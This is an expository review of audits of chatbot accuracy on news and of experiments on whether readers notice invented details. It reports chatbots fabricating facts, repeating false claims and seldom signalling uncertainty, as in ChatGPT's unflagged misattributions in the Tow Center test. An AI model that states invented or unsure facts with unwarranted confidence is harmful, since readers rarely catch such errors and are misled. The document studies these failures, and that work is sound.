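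The tools rarely signalled uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, never declined to answer, and signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times, so at least 119 of its errors (89%) carried no warning. An earlier Tow Center test had a similar result. ChatGPT gave 153 partly or entirely wrong replies, and Columbia Journalism Review counted only seven that acknowledged a problem. Copilot was the exception in the later test, declining more questions than it answered.

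The paid chatbots Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free equivalents, but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. Of Grok 3's 200 replies, 154 cited pages that didn't load, so readers couldn't have used those links to check the answers.

The task was unusual, since few people paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from, and a chatbot that names the wrong newspaper may still describe the event correctly. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), which made some of the right answers impossible to find. That excuses a tool for not finding an article, but not for giving a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer, as Copilot often did.

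Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some of the false answers came after Full Fact had published articles on the claims, so the chatbot either missed a correct page or didn't use it.

### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

Search has probably changed both how often chatbots answer and what they answer. NewsGuard's monthly test is the best record of this. NewsGuard gives each chatbot 30 prompts, which in August 2025 covered ten false claims in three styles: a neutral question, a prompt that assumes the claim is true and asks for more, and a prompt that imitates someone trying to produce misinformation.

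IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor* gives the scoring rules. A reply is a "debunk" if it refutes the false claim or labels it as misinformation, and a "non-response" if it makes a generic statement without refuting the claim. A reply that repeats the claim counts as "misinformation", even if it adds a caveat urging caution.

The final column of the table leaves out the non-responses and shows what share of the remaining replies were false.

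| Round | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunk | False, leaving out non-responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First round, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

(The debunk figures for the two Augusts are what remains after subtracting the others.)

NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots had become twice as likely to spread false claims. That is true if August 2025 is compared with August 2024, but The Decoder notes that debunks also increased. Non-responses fell by 31 points, while false claims rose by 17 and debunks by 14. The size of the increase also depends on the starting month. The rate of false claims was 30% in the first round, so the rise from there to 35% is only 5 points.

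Whether the change was good for users depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If a debunk earns one point, a non-response scores zero and a false claim loses one, the chatbots' score barely changed, going from 33 points per 100 replies to 30. If a false claim loses three points instead, their score fell from −3 to −40.

NewsGuard blames web search for exposing chatbots to what it calls a polluted information ecosystem. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies gave chatbots web access and, in the same year, updated them to answer more prompts instead of declining. NewsGuard's figures can't separate the effects of these two changes. Adding search can't explain Perplexity's decline, because it was already a search product in August 2024, when it debunked every false claim. A year later, it repeated 47% of them.

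The differences between individual chatbots are also less certain than they look, because each chatbot was tested on only 30 prompts. In August 2025, Claude had the lowest rate of false replies, at 10% (three replies), and Gemini was next at 17% (five replies).

### Answers to ordinary news questions

NewsGuard's questions start from claims it knows to be false, but most questions about the news don't. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated a larger, BBC-led audit of more typical questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025).

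At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the replies. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31%. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information and fabricated details, affected 20%.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its replies, compared with an average of about 35% for the other three assistants if each of the four supplied a quarter of the sample. Popular Information reports that the rate of major accuracy problems ranged only from 18% to 22% across the four, so Gemini's worse result was mostly due to how it credited its sources. All four would have misled readers about what had happened at roughly the same rate.

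The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each reply, which helps prevent bias for or against particular products, but a general dislike of AI summaries could still have affected their ratings. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU wants regulators to hold AI companies accountable for accuracy. But journalists are also better placed than most people to notice errors in news stories, and untrained raters would probably have missed some of these.

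The BBC's first audit found significant issues in 51% of replies, so the 45% could reflect an improvement. But the EBU claims only "some improvements", and the second round used more countries, languages and raters. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the assistants had gone through several model releases by then.

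A newer audit, from May 2026, comes from Forum AI, a start-up whose chief executive once ran news partnerships at Meta. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that it put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. On foreign policy, 35% of the answers cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. (Citing such an outlet isn't always a mistake. An answer about what the Chinese government claims might need to.)

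Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that holds up, it is the most worrying result in these audits, because polish would be a warning sign. But the whole pattern might arise because longer, more detailed answers tend to look more professional and also contain more claims that could be wrong.

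The company graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from foreign-affairs specialists. Such a grader can handle thousands of answers, but like the chatbots, it needs current and correct information about the news. Anthropic responded to the findings by asking to see the underlying data.

### A test in which chatbots did better than search engines

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Its reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They put these to popular chatbots and the largest search engines, and NPR judged the results against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

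The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June, every chatbot corrected the premise. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from any audited count.

NPR then compared how often the tools failed completely. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often. The standard was fairly generous to the search engines, since they could pass with a single accurate link, which a user would still have to choose and read.

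The short AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Together they still debunked most of the narratives, but they failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the narratives, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions and Bing for fewer than half, so the products weren't tested on quite the same questions.

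Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The second objection is partly fair, but it applies equally to the questions the chatbots answered well.

The sample is small. If one chatbot debunks 75% of 30 narratives, the usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{30}} \approx 0.15$$

so its rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Averaging several chatbots helps less than one might hope, because they all answered the same 30 questions.

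A more serious problem is that every narrative in the test was false. A chatbot that rejected every startling claim would have scored 100%, but it would also have denied that the United States had captured Maduro. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and "Why did the United States capture Maduro?" have the same form, and only current information shows which premise is false. NewsGuard's monthly test also uses only false claims. Including surprising but true claims would show whether chatbots are checking the news or just rejecting anything surprising.

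People who don't ask a chatbot about a rumour will often use a search engine instead, which can also mislead them. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his field. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

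### Why the error rates differ so much

The audits with an overall failure rate put it anywhere from about 25% to more than 60%.

| Task and date | Who judged | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Identify the source of an excerpt, February 2025 | Researchers | An incorrect answer | over 60% |
| Respond to false claims in three prompt styles, August 2025 | NewsGuard | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 35% |
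| Answer news questions, October 2025 | Journalists | Any significant issue, including sourcing | 45% |
| Answer election questions, May 2026 | Forum AI's model | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Respond to false state narratives, August 2026 | NPR | Not debunking the narrative | about 25% |

The last column does not reliably show a trend. NewsGuard took part in both the 2025 test that found chatbots twice as likely to spread false claims and the 2026 test in which they did "surprisingly well". The debunk rates were 65% in 2025 and about 75% in 2026, a much smaller difference than the headlines suggest. Part of that difference could come from the prompts, since a third of those in 2025 imitated someone trying to produce misinformation.

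A chatbot's measured error rate can depend more on how errors are defined than on which chatbot is tested. In the EBU's audit, 20% of replies had major accuracy problems, 45% had a significant issue of some kind, and 81% had errors of any size, according to MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time*. Of Forum AI's election answers, 36% had factual errors and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* judged 78% of ChatGPT-4o's answers about the 2024 UK election correct, but warns that different ways of assessing accuracy give different results.

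Accuracy also varies by language. According to tportal, the newspaper Les Echos found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. NPR's questions were all in English.

The products also change faster than anyone can audit them. Wired used free default versions, while the Tow Center included paid ones. Companies sometimes fix responses to the exact questions an audit used. After NPR sent Microsoft its failed queries, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Repeating those queries would now show an improvement, whether or not Bing had improved on others.

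Most of the audits also lack a baseline. The Tow Center chose only excerpts that Google could find, so its results can't show how often Google fails. The EBU's journalists didn't rate human-written summaries for comparison, and some of those summaries would surely have had sourcing problems too.

None of the audits in the table tested the same chatbot on the same questions with and without search, so they can't measure how many errors search prevents or causes. Wu and colleagues made that comparison, but on scientific findings instead of news. Search made GPT-5.4 better calibrated on true claims but much worse calibrated on altered ones.

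## How often do people notice a wrong or invented detail?

When a search fails to remove an error, the reader has to catch it, and readers seem to miss many errors. In one experiment, readers marked 25% of answers with small invented details as inaccurate, and 48% of answers with glaring ones. But those answers were about general knowledge, and almost none of the experiments on readers cover the news.

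### Rating an answer lower, marking it false and acting on it

Suppose that 100 people read that Dana Whitlock won 53.8% of the vote in 2022. On average, they might find this slightly less believable than the true figure, 61%, yet only 20 might mark it as false. Some of those 20 might still repeat it to a friend. Researchers can call any of these results error "detection," so it matters which one they measured.

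Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured all three. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, leaving out subjects such as politics and religion. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each question: a correct one, a "minor hallucination" with subtle inventions, and a "major hallucination" with obvious ones. In one set, something white became pale violet in the minor version and neon green in the major one, which also called this a secret kept by the world's space agencies.

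Each of 419 American adults read 18 answers, six of each type. They could like, dislike or share each answer, then rated its accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). About half saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. In the table, "marked false" means a rating of 1 or 2, and the last two columns combine people who saw the warning and people who didn't.

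| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Marked false, no warning | Marked false, warning | Liked | Shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | not reported | not reported | 71% | 15% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% | 52% | 12% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% | 34% | 11% |

Judging by the average ratings, readers did fairly well, since they put the three types in the right order. But the average minor hallucination still landed on the "accurate" side of the scale, and without a warning only a quarter of them got a rating of 1 or 2. (The other three-quarters didn't all fool the reader. A rating of 3 meant "unsure", and the paper doesn't report how many people chose it.)

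People's likes and shares only loosely matched their ratings. They shared major hallucinations about three-quarters as often as correct answers, and they liked more than half of the minor ones. They clicked these buttons before anyone asked them about accuracy, which is probably closer to ordinary reading. ChatGPT has buttons similar to the like button, and OpenAI uses the clicks to improve its models. If users approve of minor hallucinations half the time, their feedback has the same weakness as the ratings that developers collect in post-training.

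The warning helped a little. It lowered the ratings of false answers but not those of correct ones. However, it explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in ratings of the false answers, and it had no significant effect on liking or sharing. Participants saw the warning for about 15 minutes, and people who use a chatbot every day may stop noticing one.

Nahar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent these errors on purpose, so they may differ from the ones chatbots make by accident. The minor version in the colour example also added the word "surprisingly", which could have made readers suspicious. People might therefore catch fewer than a quarter of invented details that come without such a clue, as in "She took office in 2022 after winning 53.8% of the vote".

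### How many wrong answers get past a reader

Catching half of the errors is less useful if the reader also rejects many correct answers.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the best chatbots correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about events that had been in the news for only hours. So suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that a reader accepts half of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the reader accepts 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 720 of the 900 right ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

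$$\frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.065$$

where *e* is the chatbot's error rate, and *a<sub>w</sub>* and *a<sub>r</sub>* are the shares of wrong and right answers that the reader accepts. The reader has lowered the error rate from 10% to 6.5%. To do so, they rejected 230 answers, of which 180 were right.

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
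|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 75% | 80% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 13.5% |

The second row assumes that readers accepted every minor hallucination they didn't mark as false in the 2024 experiment. Their judgement would then remove almost none of the errors. This assumption is pessimistic because it counts readers who answered "unsure" as having accepted the answer. The last row uses the 20% rate of major accuracy problems in the EBU's audit, which may be closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice test.

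In the third row, the reader is as suspicious of right answers as of wrong ones, and the error rate doesn't change. Scepticism helps only if the reader is more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones.

### Readers' confidence compared with the model's

Steyvers and colleagues, who introduced the calibration gap and the discrimination gap, tested whether people can tell if a model's answer is right. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers measured the models' internal confidence using their output probabilities, which participants never saw.

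In the first experiment, participants read the models' explanations unedited. AUROC measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and questions | Participants | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence | Discrimination gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, exam | 41 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, exam | 39 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
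| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 42 | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers moderately well. Readers did only slightly better than chance, so the text conveyed little of the information in those probabilities. On the exam questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject weren't clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5's answers, their AUROC was 0.600, against 0.579 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

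Readers' confidence was much worse calibrated than the models' own, with an expected calibration error of about 0.29 in the GPT-3.5 experiments. On the exam questions, most of the error was overconfidence, because people often put a high probability on wrong answers being right.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from every level of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right, PaLM 2 got 50% and GPT-4o mini got 63%. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate how likely these answers were to be correct. The poor AUROC is better evidence of a problem, because overestimating every answer by the same amount wouldn't lower it.

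In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that the researchers had varied in confidence and length. The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one had 34. The shortest version had about 9 words and gave no reasons.

The phrase "I am not sure" made readers considerably less confident in an answer. Longer explanations made them more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that adding three sentences about Whitlock's career to the Port Ellery reply would make readers more confident in the 53.8% figure without giving them any better reason to believe it.

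Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They reused their existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. In this selection, both gaps narrowed for all three models. The result is promising, but nobody in the study used a chatbot whose hedges were reliable. With practice, people might rely on such hedges more, or they might start to skip over them.

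Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't have a better one. A reader who doubts an answer about the news has the advantage of being able to look it up.

### Reading an answer next to search results

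Looking things up seems to help, although less than one might expect. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on minor and major hallucinations with 560 Americans and answers from three newer models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1). One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group ran the search themselves, using a search bar with a query already typed in, which they could change.

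| Type of answer | Average rating, no search | Average rating, results shown | Average rating, reader searches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search, people rated correct answers only 0.32 points above minor hallucinations. Showing people search results widened this difference to 0.62, and letting them search widened it to 0.74. Showing the results lowered a typical reader's rating of false answers by a little over a third of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call a small to medium effect.

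The remaining errors are harder to excuse than in the earlier experiment, because about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Minor hallucinations still scored well above the middle of the scale on average. The paper reports only average ratings, so despite its title, it doesn't show how many people marked a false answer as false.

People who searched for themselves became more confident in their judgements of correct answers. Participants with and without search were less sure of their ratings of minor hallucinations than of major ones. Those who had search results also rated the model lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 among those without. A company that helps users find errors may therefore get lower satisfaction scores.

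Newer models may also write more believable falsehoods. Without search or a warning, correct answers had the same average rating in both experiments, 3.98. But the average rating for minor hallucinations rose from 3.29 with GPT-3.5 to 3.66 with the newer models, and for major ones from 2.56 to 3.01. The prompts used to produce the errors also differed between the experiments, so the newer models may not explain the whole increase.

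Search results could even mislead readers about recent events, since old pages would seem to confirm an outdated answer. Neither experiment tested this, because TruthfulQA's questions are mostly about things that don't change from month to month.

### People who set out to find errors

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people with programming experience, mostly students, to compare answers from the free version of ChatGPT with human-written answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Participants could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

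Participants still failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. Self-rated familiarity with the topic made no significant difference, much as in the exam experiments. However, they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, so they had roughly four minutes to check each pair of answers. The 39% is a rough figure because there were only 12 participants and five wrong ChatGPT answers in the set.

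Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the set were wrong, so even someone choosing among them at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time.

Kabir and colleagues also checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions themselves. It was wrong on 47% of the questions posted before its release in November 2022, and on 58% of the newer ones. Readers also have fewer good sources for checking answers to the newer questions, as they do with recent events. Current models write much better code, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

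Students were about as good at finding a stronger model's mistakes. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students had to find three mistakes in a solution by OpenAI's o1. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. In total, they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. One student solved the problem independently, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know what to do next.

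Errors in single words may be easier to spot. In the brain-recording experiment reported in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), participants judged 84% of 120 items correctly. But this figure combines true and false items. If half the items were false, someone who accepted every true item and caught only 68% of the false ones would also score 84%.

### What people report about their own experience

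Surveys suggest that users are well aware that chatbots get details wrong or invent them. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% weren't sure. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84% of the students reported getting incorrect or confusing answers.

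These figures count only the errors that people noticed. Someone who remembers three wrong answers may have received three and caught them all, or received thirty and missed 27. Someone who reports no errors may have had a reliable chatbot, or may have believed everything it got wrong. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants acknowledged this possibility: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

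The way people find errors makes the undercount worse. Among those who reported experience of hallucinations, 58% said they recognised the error by the answer's poor quality. This helps them catch answers that contradict themselves or make no sense, but they would miss an invented vote share in a well-written reply and so have no reason to report it in a survey. Some participants seem to have realised this while filling in the form. After seeing an example of a hallucination, one wrote that every earlier answer from an AI now felt unsafe.

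Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. In a little over half of the useful comments, students said they relied on reading alone, most often judging that the answer was illogical or inconsistent. In the other 46%, they said they checked the answer in some way. One student asked for a scientist's biography, got a detailed reply with dates and achievements, and discovered only by looking online that some of the facts were wrong or made up.

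Of the comments about checking, 70% mentioned another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook. The other 30% described going back to the same model, for example to ask the question again and see whether the answer changed. Asking again works better for catching fabricated details than stale answers, which a model may repeat every time.

Students also have a good reason to check their coursework, and many of them know the subject. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. People reading about the news out of interest probably check even less.

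### Do the same results hold for news?

Only one of the experiments on readers described here used news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of which were true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact checks by ChatGPT, and others also saw fact checks written by people. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

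ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it got three right, called four false and expressed uncertainty about the other 13. The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Fact checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, and hardly changed what people shared.

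The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false are the closest thing in this research to a wrong chatbot answer about the news. Belief in them fell by about 13 points among people who had to see the fact check, so the error misled some readers but not all. It is hard to know whether the others noticed the mistake, ignored the fact check or never believed the headline in the first place. Four headlines are also very few, and the researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis.

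Participants judged a headline with a verdict attached, which is different from spotting one wrong number in a long answer. A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which ordinary readers tried to find errors in chatbot answers about the news, although some may exist. The nearest was *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), in which three evaluators judged 50 examples to test a method for correcting AI summaries. It measured whether the corrections made the summaries seem more reliable, but didn't test whether readers would have caught the original errors.

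Such errors do reach readers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 100 published articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. At least one hallucinated claim appeared in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics and misdated events. Any checks the newspapers made before publication had missed these errors, but the study didn't test how many readers noticed them.

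Without experiments on news, nobody knows how often people recognise a stale answer, and none of the experiments here included one. The false answers in *Fakes of Varying Shades* had never been true, but a stale answer once was, so someone in Port Ellery may clearly remember Whitlock being mayor. Both hallucination experiments also left out politics. DeVerna and colleagues found that when ChatGPT was unsure about a true headline, people were less likely to believe the headline if it went against their own party.

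People might notice errors in news more or less often than the experiments suggest. Millions of people hear the result of a national election from several sources, so they might catch a chatbot's mistake about it more often. Hardly anyone remembers a small-town mayor's share of the vote from four years ago, so readers might catch a wrong figure less often.

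## Why do people miss invented details?

Most explanations of why readers accept false details are older than chatbots. Psychologists developed them using trivia statements, trick questions and human speakers, so applying them to a chatbot's answer about the news often means extrapolating from other material. A reader could miss the invented 53.8% for several of these reasons at once.

### Text that is easy to read

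People are more likely to judge a statement true if it is easy to process, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, such a statement tends to "feel right", and people usually act on the feeling without asking where it came from. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in the real world.

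Researchers usually make a statement easier to process by repeating it. Participants read a list of statements, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

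Polished prose is easy to read for reasons other than repetition, and the evidence that this kind of ease makes statements seem true is weaker than the evidence for repetition. *Processing of veracity cues* describes a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, in which people read statements in black or yellow letters on white. They judged the yellow statements true about as often as expected by chance and the black ones more often, whether or not the statements were true. But Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, report that later studies of visual contrast have given mixed results. Vogel, Silva and colleagues found that repeating the content had more influence on judgements of truth, while contrast had more influence on judgements of beauty.

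In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), readers found generated passages clearer and slightly more engaging than human-written ones, but rated the two about equally competent and trustworthy. If clarity alone produced trust, readers should have rated the generated passages as more trustworthy.

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. When readers saw only the text, they rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

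That comment fits the fluency explanation, but every summary in the experiment was fluent, so the ratings can't show that fluency caused the mistakes. The unlabeled summaries also differed in topic. The fabricated ones were about silk or matcha, and the true one was about quantum computing, which readers may have felt less sure about.

### Details that fit their sentence

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson, who first studied this "Moses illusion" in 1981, found that people gave such answers to 52.3% of their trick questions. When Nixon replaced Moses, the illusion disappeared. One leading explanation, partial matching, is that people compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember and accept the whole if enough of it fits. This would explain why people miss Moses,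 who fits a story from the Bible, but notice Nixon.

In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested whether people fall for trick questions because they aren't trying. The possible answers included "can't say", and some students won 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. Students with no money at stake fell for an average of 9.58 of 20 trick questions. Those with money at stake fell for 8.05, only 16% fewer. Another experiment checked afterwards whether participants knew the correct names. Leaving out the questions where they didn't lowered the error rate only from 54% to 52%.

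A language model's errors should tend to resemble replacing Noah with Moses rather than with Nixon, because the model assigns high probability to words that fit the context. For example, it should be more likely to invent a vote share of 53.8% for a mayoral election than one of 538%. This is consistent with the earlier finding that readers marked glaring inventions as false about twice as often as subtle ones.

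But the illusion concerns facts that people already know, so it may explain why readers miss outdated details better than why they miss invented ones. Someone in Port Ellery who knows that Whitlock lost in June could read "Mayor Whitlock opened the new library in August" and think only about the library. This is an inference, since the Moses experiments used short questions, not chatbot answers. Hardly anyone remembers the true vote share, so partial matching can't be the main reason readers miss the invented 53.8%.

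### Confidence and detail as signs of knowledge

Readers who can't judge a claim themselves can rely on their impression of whoever makes it. People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut called the confidence heuristic, and they treat specific details similarly.

Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, had 100 people describe pictures and take quizzes on the same subjects. Another 160 people then read pairs of descriptions and chose which writer had probably scored higher. One description read "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park", which correctly names the man in the picture but credits him with Michael Crichton's book.

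Counting details worked fairly well as a way to judge people. Writers who scored above 90% gave about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%, and only 14% of all specific statements were false. Bower and colleagues then modelled the readers' choices between writers *A* and *B*. Leaving out a constant, their result was

$$P(\text{choose } A) = f\bigl(0.32\,(n_A - n_B) - 0.36\,\theta\,(m_A - m_B)\bigr)$$

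where *n* is the number of specific statements, *m* is the number of those that are false, *θ* is the reader's own quiz score from 0 to 1, and *f* converts the total into a probability.

Each additional true detail adds 0.32 to a writer's total. A false detail also adds 0.32 for being a detail, but loses 0.36*θ*, where *θ* is the reader's knowledge score as a fraction. For a reader who scored 50%, a false detail adds 0.14, so it still makes the writer look more knowledgeable, with a little under half the effect of a true one. For a reader who scored 90%, the effect is almost zero. Even well-informed readers gave no credit for a false detail but barely held it against the writer.

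This shortcut is riskier with a chatbot, which can give a vote share to one decimal place without any record of the result. Bower and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to generated text, but they tested only descriptions written by people. The evidence on confidence is more direct because Steyvers and colleagues used generated answers in their experiments on hedging and length. But longer explanations aren't necessarily more specific, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of detail.

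### Believing by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposes in his truth-default theory that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. This usually works because most people are honest most of the time. Suspicion can come from an apparent motive to lie, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else.

The Port Ellery reply gives a reader few of these reasons for doubt. The chatbot has no obvious motive to overstate or understate Whitlock's vote, its sentences are consistent, and the reader doesn't know the facts. The remaining reason for doubt is the general warning that chatbots make mistakes, and a similar warning had only a small effect on ratings in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

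Levine's theory is about deception between people, and the evidence from generated text fits it only loosely. Average ratings near 6 out of 10 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues don't look like general belief. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed people identical information presented either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results, and on average people trusted the AI version less. (This result was less robust than their others.)

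However, both experiments asked participants how much they trusted or believed the text. That question may make people suspicious, so a rating experiment could underestimate how readily they believe an answer when nobody asks them to judge it.

### Why recent events make errors harder to notice

People who ask a chatbot what happened yesterday usually don't know, so they can't check the answer against memory. Psychologists disagree about how well remembering the facts protects people from believing false claims. Schmidt and Heck compare two models of the illusory truth effect that differ in what people consult first.

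Let *K* be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the probability that they rely on ease or familiarity, and *G* the probability that they guess "true" when they have neither. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability of accepting a false statement is

$$(1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

If ease can override knowledge, it is

$$F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

If *F* = 0.3 and *G* = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, someone with an 80% chance of retrieving the fact would accept 13% of false statements under the first formula and 37% under the second. Schmidt and Heck's three experiments support the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones, as the second formula implies, but they can't rule out the first.

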